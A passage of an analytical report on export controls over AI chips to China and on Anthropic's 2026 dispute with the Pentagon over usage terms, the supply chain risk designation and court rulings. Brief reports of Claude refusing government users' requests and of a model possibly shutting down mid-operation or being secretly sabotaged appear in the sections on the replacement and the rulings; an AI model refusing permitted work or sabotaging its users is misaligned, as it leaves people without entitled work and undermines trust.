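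A company can sometimes go to court to enforce its refusal. In 2018 the drug maker Alvogen accused Nevada of obtaining its midazolam improperly, and a judge blocked the planned execution. The distributor McKesson made a similar complaint against Arkansas in 2017, but the state's Supreme Court let the executions go ahead. Contract terms gave the companies a chance to regain control of goods they had already sold, but the outcome depended on the courts of the state they were trying not to supply.

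Governments can also use laws and contracts to guard against refusal. State secrecy laws protected pharmacies from public pressure. Israel's 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon reportedly goes further, forbidding the companies to restrict Israel's use of their services even when that use breaks their usual terms. If that clause covers Unit 8200, the unit's planned move to Amazon would also protect it from another refusal like Microsoft's.

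## Can states acting together keep AI capabilities from a government?

A state can forbid all exporters under its law to sell, including those that want to. Since October 2022 the United States and a few allies have used this power to try to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, from China. Chinese companies have still obtained a great deal of computing power by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and making their own, but they have far less than American companies. Models have been harder to withhold than chips. Chinese developers now publish strong open-weight models, so a government could still download one even if every American vendor refused to supply it.

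### Who makes AI chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train and run large AI models. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines, and Japanese and American companies supply most of the other equipment. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly enough to keep it from idling. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all of this memory.

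A target can buy finished chips unless every seller refuses, as in Hirshleifer's weakest-link problem. But a target that wants to make its own chips needs every part of the supply chain, so one country's refusal can stop it if nobody else makes the same thing. The United States also has leverage over foreign suppliers, because it requires licences for many foreign goods made with American technology and ASML builds part of its most advanced machines in California.

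### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It acted alone, so Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could legally take over sales that their American competitors lost. The three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan introduced licences for 23 types of equipment that July. The Netherlands, which had withheld extreme ultraviolet machines from China since 2019, extended its controls to some of ASML's older types of machine in September. The allies had narrowed the gap in the controls within 11 months. Only three governments had to agree, whereas the EU took years to get round Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

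The United States has been less consistent about chips. Nvidia designed versions for China that fell just below the 2022 limits, so Washington tightened the limits in October 2023. It also controlled more chipmaking equipment and extended those controls to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then developed a weaker chip, the H20, and sold almost $18 billion worth to China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the American research group Epoch AI, records that Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, and that China then restricted imports.

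The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Industry and allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. In January 2026 the administration also relaxed its policy on selling China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Officials would now consider licence applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and checks on who can use the chips remotely.

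China could also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced worldwide export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The next month it agreed to suspend them. In exchange, the United States suspended for a year a rule that had extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. In the earlier model of refusal, a threat like China's adds to m.

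Washington tightened the controls again in November 2026, this time on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies.

### Smuggled chips

Researchers measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. The estimate's 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

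The estimate combines two approaches. One starts from indictments and news reports about chips that left legal supply chains, and gives a median of about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each seems to sell, and gives about 700,000.

Two alleged schemes make up about 90% of the documented cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, though the indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers that reached China. The other concerns the Singaporean company Megaspeed, where an Nvidia audit could not find about 50,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling (Grunewald, 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). If the allegation against Megaspeed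 is wrong, the documented total falls by up to 40%. But most smuggling may never be discovered. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had uncovered between 10% and 80% of it, which accounts for much of the uncertainty in its estimate.

Trade figures also point to large-scale smuggling of chips into China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nvidia used to call smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he did believe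 smuggling was happening.

By Epoch AI's figures, smuggled chips cost perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. That is a smaller premium than Russia pays for Chinese machine tools, and large technology companies can afford it.

### Rented computing

Until November 2026 Chinese companies could legally rent chips they were not allowed to buy. In May the US Commerce Department confirmed that its licence requirement for buyers covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated (Holland & Knight, 2026). But a Malaysian or Singaporean company could still buy the chips and rent them out. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

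The amount of compute that Chinese companies rent is even less certain than the amount they smuggle. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure counts only what Chinese companies are known to rent, while the upper one includes all the capacity that might be available for commercial rent worldwide. King thinks the true amount is probably close to the lower figure. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, gives 1 million for 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

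That forecast came before the new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The US export control agency, BIS (2026), said the rule should stop buyers from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies from China or other countries under American arms embargoes. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked sites. An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips developers need to train a leading model.

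Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

Suppliers reacted at once. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. But the paper notes that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies have preferred third countries because Washington can monitor computing more easily on its own territory.

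### Equipment and parts bought in time

Chinese chipmakers stocked up on chipmaking machines while the allies were still tightening their rules. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, and to nearly half in early 2024. A US House committee reported in October 2025 that Chinese companies had spent $38 billion in 2024 on equipment from the five largest toolmakers, 66% more than in 2022. Differences between the allies' rules had let Dutch and Japanese companies sell to some Chinese factories that American companies could not supply. The machines last many years if their owners can get parts and repairs, and the controls on servicing have gaps.

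This equipment lets China make large numbers of fairly advanced chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. But ASML's refusal to sell extreme ultraviolet machines has held. Without them, SMIC probably can't improve much on its current generation of chips before 2030, and TSMC already fits about twice as many transistors into the same area.

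Chinese companies also stockpiled memory, buying more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. That was enough for 1 to 2 million AI chips, and the stock will probably run out in 2026. Fruchart and colleagues found little stockpiling before UN arms embargoes, but China's stockpile kept production going for about two years.

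### Huawei's chips

The telecoms company Huawei, which designs the Ascend chips, is China's leading designer of AI chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises a long Epoch AI study of Huawei's chip production. Huawei will make an estimated 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia. Because each one is much weaker than Nvidia's, they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100.

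Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower type of memory, and the rest use high-bandwidth memory that was stockpiled or smuggled. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained circuits made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Some apparently domestic production has therefore depended on foreign parts that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

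*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye estimated the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips it probably held. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

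A lack of buildings or electricity can't explain this. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's total data centre capacity at 24 gigawatts, more than 40% of America's 56. China is much further behind in chips.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has had mixed results with Huawei's Ascend chips. It tried to train its R2 model on them but went back to Nvidia when Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run. Running a finished model is less demanding. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) describes a reported plan to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre. That would be half of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output of the 950DT, and would match only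 about 80,000 Nvidia H100s.

Other companies may have done better at training. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

### How much computing power did the controls deny?

The table puts the main estimates on a common scale.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Uncertainty |
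|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips, 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| Computing rented abroad, 2026 | About 1 million | 670,000 to 9 million |
| Licensed H200s, December 2025 to November 2026 | About 40,000 | One analyst's estimate (Grunewald) |
| Huawei's production, 2026 | 880,000 | At most about 6% of Nvidia's output |
| Nvidia's production, 2026 | 23 million | Estimate for all its customers |

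Chinese companies accounted for roughly 20% of Nvidia's data centre sales before the United States tightened the rules in 2023. If they could buy freely and took 20% of Nvidia's output in 2026, they would get 4.6 million H100-equivalents. If smuggling instead continued at its 2025 rate, the four Chinese sources in the table would add up to about 2.4 million, or half as much. If the November rule also ended renting altogether, the total would fall to 1.4 million, or 30% of what they would get by buying freely.

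This crude calculation treats all the rented chips as new in 2026 and does not count the chips Huawei would have made anyway toward the controls' effect, so the true loss could be larger. But without the controls, Beijing might have limited imports itself to protect Chinese chipmakers, as it did with the H20, in which case the controls denied less.

The effect on models has been smaller. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a republished commentary, predicted in April 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, although the United States would keep a large advantage in computing power. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the American lead before the latest restrictions at three to six months and expects it to grow to about nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also says the lag could be nine months.

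The lag of a few months between the best models may understate the effect of such a large restriction, because the lag doesn't measure how many people or agencies can use the models. A country short of chips may train one excellent model and still be unable to run it for everyone who wants it.

### A preserved gap or faster substitution?

Supporters of the controls emphasise the gap in computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. It warns that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

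Critics think the controls created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Chinese companies held 41% of the home market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95% in 2022 to 55%. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the chip shortage to the spread of efficient open-weight models and notes that Chinese chips are starting to be used to train models as well as run them. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese companies had largely overcome the restrictions, but Huawei has an interest in that conclusion.

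A rise in Huawei's market share is weak evidence that China is replacing foreign chips faster, because Huawei's share rises when Nvidia sells less in China, even if Huawei makes no extra chips. China was also trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022, and set up a large state investment fund to do so in 2014. The critics have a better argument about the feedback Huawei now gets from Chinese developers. Epoch AI explains that Nvidia improved its software partly by fixing problems that leading AI developers found. Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have a reason to help Huawei in the same way. So far, though, they still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

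Three developments would help to tell the two readings apart:

- **Huawei's output after the foreign memory runs out.** If production in 2027 and 2028 rises well above 1% of Nvidia's without smuggled memory, substitution is happening faster than Epoch AI expects.
- **The lag in models after the November rule.** If it grows as rented computing disappears, a lack of chips is holding Chinese developers back. If it stays the same, better methods or home-made chips may be making up the loss, or the rule may be leaking.
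- **Sales where buyers can choose.** Exports would show whether Huawei can compete with Nvidia without protection. In September 2026 Huawei postponed its international launch because it could not meet demand at home, as Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports.

The two readings may also apply to different periods. The evidence for a gap is strong up to about 2030. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2030 to be at most 18% of what Nvidia will make in 2028. The case for substitution mainly concerns later years, when Huawei plans to make denser chips by stacking circuits vertically. A government that cares most about the next few years could reasonably accept the risk of a stronger competitor later.

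### Can states or vendors withhold models?

American vendors have imposed their own restrictions on Chinese customers. OpenAI stopped serving developers in China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies that Chinese owners control, wherever they operate. Vendors can close an account when they discover who is behind it, but people in China have continued to access the models through resellers and false identities.

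Vendors also accuse Chinese companies of distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that US officials warned distillation could in some cases infringe intellectual property rights. According to Parekh, Washington and the American developers moved in November 2026 to restrict distillation along with smuggled and rented chips.

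It is unclear how much of Chinese models' capability comes from distillation. If much of it does, better detection should widen the gap, but in the same months as the new rule on data centres, so researchers will struggle to separate the two effects. Blocking an account prevents only future copying, because the company using it keeps the outputs it has already collected.

Users can run open-weight models without an account. Everlyn and colleagues call GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 the latest in a series of striking open-weight releases from China, and American companies have released such models too. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama for military use. Meta's usage terms forbade this, but Meta could not withdraw a model the researchers already had.

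The United States nearly imposed export controls on model weights, the parameters a model learns in training. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful models, but it exempted open-weight models, whose weights are published. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised cloud providers to ask whether customers training a model intended to export it. In November 2026 the United States formally removed the control on weights along with most of the rest of the rule. The country now restricts the chips and much of the rented computing that a Chinese company could use to train a model, but has no dedicated control on exporting the model.

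### What an AI supplier group would need

Some researchers have proposed permanent arrangements. In 2022 Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, and Emily Weinstein suggested a new export control group of close allies with broader aims than Wassenaar's. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international body certify how well each country oversees civilian AI. Members could then refuse specialised chips to uncertified countries, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses buyers that don't accept inspection.

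The countries that would have to join depend on what the group lists.

| What the group might list | Who would have to agree | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Older machines, stockpiles, weak controls on servicing |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | Stockpiles, smuggling, Chinese production |
| AI chips | United States, Taiwan, South Korea; China too if it begins to export many | Smuggling, older chips |
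| Rented computing | The same countries, plus those with large data centres, such as Malaysia and Singapore | False customers, data centres below the threshold |
| Unpublished model weights | United States, China and any other country with a leading developer | Theft, distillation, open-weight models |

A group for machines and memory would be small and have a good chance of holding, since American law already reaches most of the companies. The main diplomatic problem is Taiwan, which belongs to none of the existing export control groups. China would object to Taiwan's membership, and any country that wanted good relations with Beijing might hesitate to join. The allies could keep the arrangement informal, as they did in 2023, but a new government in any of them could then abandon it more easily.

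Inspection would be the hardest part of restricting chips and rented computing. Nuclear inspectors can measure how much uranium or plutonium a plant holds. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre, but the count wouldn't show how they are used, because the same chips can run both hospital software and military models. Members would therefore need records of who uses large amounts of computing, which cloud companies and their customers may not want to share. Members would also have to revise the technical thresholds often, because Nvidia designed chips to fall just below earlier thresholds.

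Without China, the group would do little to restrict access to AI models. The nuclear group brought in rival powers because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. China has no comparable reason to stop its developers from publishing models, and the published models attract users abroad. If China joined a group that decided by consensus, it could block controls aimed at itself, as Russia has done in Wassenaar.

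An excluded government could still run large models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so it can run one copy for a modest number of users. A government with 1,000 smuggled H100s could run about 125 copies. It could not train a leading model on so few chips, and it would depend on developers in other countries for better models. If those developers stopped publishing their models, the government's best model would fall further behind each month. The group could therefore limit how much AI such a government used and how quickly it got newer models.

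Other states have little chance of denying AI to the US government. According to King's figures, American cloud providers hold about 80% of the world's advanced AI computing power, and American companies make the strongest unpublished models. The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could in theory stop supplying the United States, but the last three rely on it for their defence, and the chips it already has would keep working for years. American AI companies are therefore the suppliers whose refusal might matter.

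## What happened when Anthropic refused the US military's terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Rival vendors accepted the Pentagon's terms, and within about seven months the Pentagon had reportedly stopped using Claude. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened much more revenue than the company's military contract was worth.

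### How the dispute began

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 they signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's military usage terms allowed more than its commercial terms did, including offensive cyber operations. But the military terms always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

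Anthropic could enforce these bans only through the contract. It couldn't see what military users asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a new platform for more than 3 million military staff and contractors. The Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

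On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

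Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove its products within 180 days.

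The negotiations continued regardless. On 2 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Anthropic "a hostile party" in the memo that justified the designation. On 4 March he sent Amodei new contract wording and told him "we are very close here".

### What the rival vendors accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". A few days before the deadline, Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly agreed to let the military use its Grok models on classified systems for any lawful purpose. OpenAI made its own deal hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

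OpenAI accepted the lawful-use standard but said its contract kept limits on the same two subjects, ruling out mass domestic surveillance and keeping humans responsible for the use of force. It also said its own safety systems would remain in place. In early March, after criticism, it announced more explicit wording on the surveillance of Americans. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

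Google's Gemini models had been on GenAI.mil since December 2025, and in April the company reportedly signed an agreement for classified work that also allowed any lawful purpose. The contract reportedly included a statement that the military should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

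If these accounts are right, the Pentagon was willing to accept some wording about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but not a vendor's ban on something the law allowed. If a limit only restates the law, the Pentagon's own lawyers decide what it permits. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's and Google's limits restrict more than the law does without seeing the full contracts.

Some employees of rival companies supported Anthropic, though their employers kept selling to the Pentagon. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that OpenAI and Google employees signed in a personal capacity.

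### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon signed contracts with other vendors within days but took months to move the work. The table counts days from Trump's order of 27 February. It draws on Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), and BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

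| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | State of the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | 101 | Pentagon still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models for classified systems |
| 31 August | 185 | ChatGPT and Grok join Gemini on GenAI.mil, for unclassified work |
| 10 September | 195 | About 90% of classified work moved, according to Michael |
| 5 October | 220 | BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools |

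The 180-day deadline fell on 1 September, so the Pentagon seems to have missed it by about a month. Accounts differ on when Maven, the military data system that Palantir runs, stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that all the work there had moved "months ago", but other sources reportedly said Claude was still in Maven until shortly before the BBC's report. Both could be right if most users had switched while some parts of the system still relied on Claude.

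The Pentagon never had to manage without a leading model, because it could keep using Claude while it tested and installed others. Anthropic could hardly have prevented this, since it couldn't shut down the models it had already delivered. Even an abrupt refusal would have deprived the Pentagon only of new versions and technical help.

The change did cause disruption. Trade associations told the California court that their members had lost contracts and had to re-engineer products that used Claude. Both contractors and the Pentagon bore costs, and nobody seems to have calculated the total.

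The Pentagon has also reduced its dependence on any single AI supplier. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whichever company made it. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Users building applications choose among them. If one of these vendors refused next year, the Pentagon could probably replace it faster than it replaced Anthropic.

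### Did the Pentagon end up with worse models?

Michael said that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. Sankar said that replacing Claude had no operational impact. Both men had an interest in saying so, because Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and Sankar's company, Palantir, sells Maven to the Pentagon. Michael was also comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with a product the Pentagon was phasing out, so users may have preferred ChatGPT partly because it was newer.

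Few accounts from users are available. One US official, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent that 20 minutes with it achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference largely on missing features: GenAI.mil did not let staff build AI agents, connect their own software to the models or use them inside their email. Claude had never been on GenAI.mil because of the dispute, so the comparison does not show that the system got worse by losing Claude. The complaint is better evidence that government systems lag behind commercial ones than that ChatGPT or Grok is worse than Claude.

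There are other signs that officials valued Anthropic's models. Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". In April, according to news reports that the California court cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos, a new model Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Some officials evidently thought Mythos could do things other models could not, or at least that it was worth having alongside them.

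For some tasks, though, the replacements may be better because they refuse less. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Settling the question would require testing Claude and its replacements on the same military tasks and the same system, and no results of such a test are public.

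### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, the court in California suspended the measures challenged there. But on 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
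|---|---|---|
| Legal power | A procurement law for national security systems (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The 2018 supply chain security law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| Measures at issue | That designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The second designation |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | Pentagon won, 2–1 |

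In the California case, Michael first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. The Pentagon later dropped this argument and said instead that the company might secretly sabotage a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Judge Rita Lin concluded that only "trust" distinguished Anthropic from its rivals, and that the government distrusted it because of its public criticism. She also thought Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act undermined his case, since it implied the military needed Claude. But Lin did not question the Pentagon's right to choose another vendor.

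The D.C. Circuit's majority thought the Pentagon had reasonable grounds for concern. According to Reuters, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that military operations could fail if "overly constrained AI models" shut down unexpectedly. He also mentioned a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

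The disagreement is partly about how much control Anthropic's terms gave the company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* puts the government's case well when it argues that a company can decline the military's business but shouldn't become part of military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a ban. A commander in the middle of an operation might not be able to wait for an answer.

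On the other hand, Anthropic had no technical means to enforce such a veto. A commander who ignored the ban would have broken the contract but could have kept using Claude, unless the model refused. Anthropic also said it had never objected to a particular military operation. Michael replied that one of its executives had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation, but Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

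The second designation is still in force, so the Pentagon and its contractors may not use Claude in Pentagon systems. The California ruling protects Anthropic's other business by blocking Trump's government-wide order and letting defence contractors deal with Anthropic on unrelated work. The government had already appealed against the court's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

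On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

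### What one refusal can show about a joint one

Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon two uses of its product but never stopped selling to it altogether. The Pentagon then decided to stop buying. The case is therefore stronger evidence about vendors that insist on usage terms than about vendors that withhold their product. The Pentagon did not accept Anthropic's terms, and it found other vendors that met its basic demand.

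The case also shows that a government can do much more to punish a refusal than take its business elsewhere. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. By comparison, its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the measures. Such losses add to m, the cost of refusing in the earlier model.

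These are Anthropic's own estimates. The California court blocked the broadest measures within a month, and the government pointed out that the company's valuation had risen. But other vendors deciding whether to refuse would have to consider what the government might do before a court stopped it. The D.C. Circuit has also let one of the two designations stand so far.

The seven months it took to replace Claude are weak evidence of how long the Pentagon would need if every leading American vendor refused, because most of the replacements came from companies that would have to take part in such a refusal. Nemotron is an exception because it is open-weight, but Sankar did not say how much of the work it does. The case also does not test the Defense Production Act, since Hegseth had little reason to force Anthropic to supply Claude when OpenAI, Google and xAI were willing to sell.

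## Could AI companies sustain a joint refusal against a government?

Three American companies make the strongest public AI models, so a joint refusal would need fewer members than most earlier supply restrictions. It might hold for some time against a foreign government, especially if Washington supported it. A refusal aimed at the US government would probably break down, because Washington can punish vendors that refuse, and most vendors have already agreed to supply it for any lawful use. Even if the refusal held, the government could use open-weight models instead, which are roughly three to six months behind the strongest models.

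### Refusing all supply or insisting on the same terms

AI companies could all stop selling to a government, or they could all sell on the same usage terms. The main attempt in 2026 sought only common terms. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that the letter urged both companies to keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The Pentagon could still have bought the models for other uses.

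Shared conditions of sale would resemble the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members sell reactors to buyers that accept inspection. Such conditions cost AI vendors less than a full refusal, because vendors keep most of the revenue if the government accepts them. They also give the government less reason to look for a substitute. But they are harder to monitor than a refusal, because outsiders can often find out whether a company has signed a contract but have little chance of learning what a military does with a model.

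A company can also turn down a single project. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Google then signed a classified contract covering "any lawful government purpose", so its general-purpose model is available for many other weapons programmes.

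### How AI vendors compare with earlier suppliers

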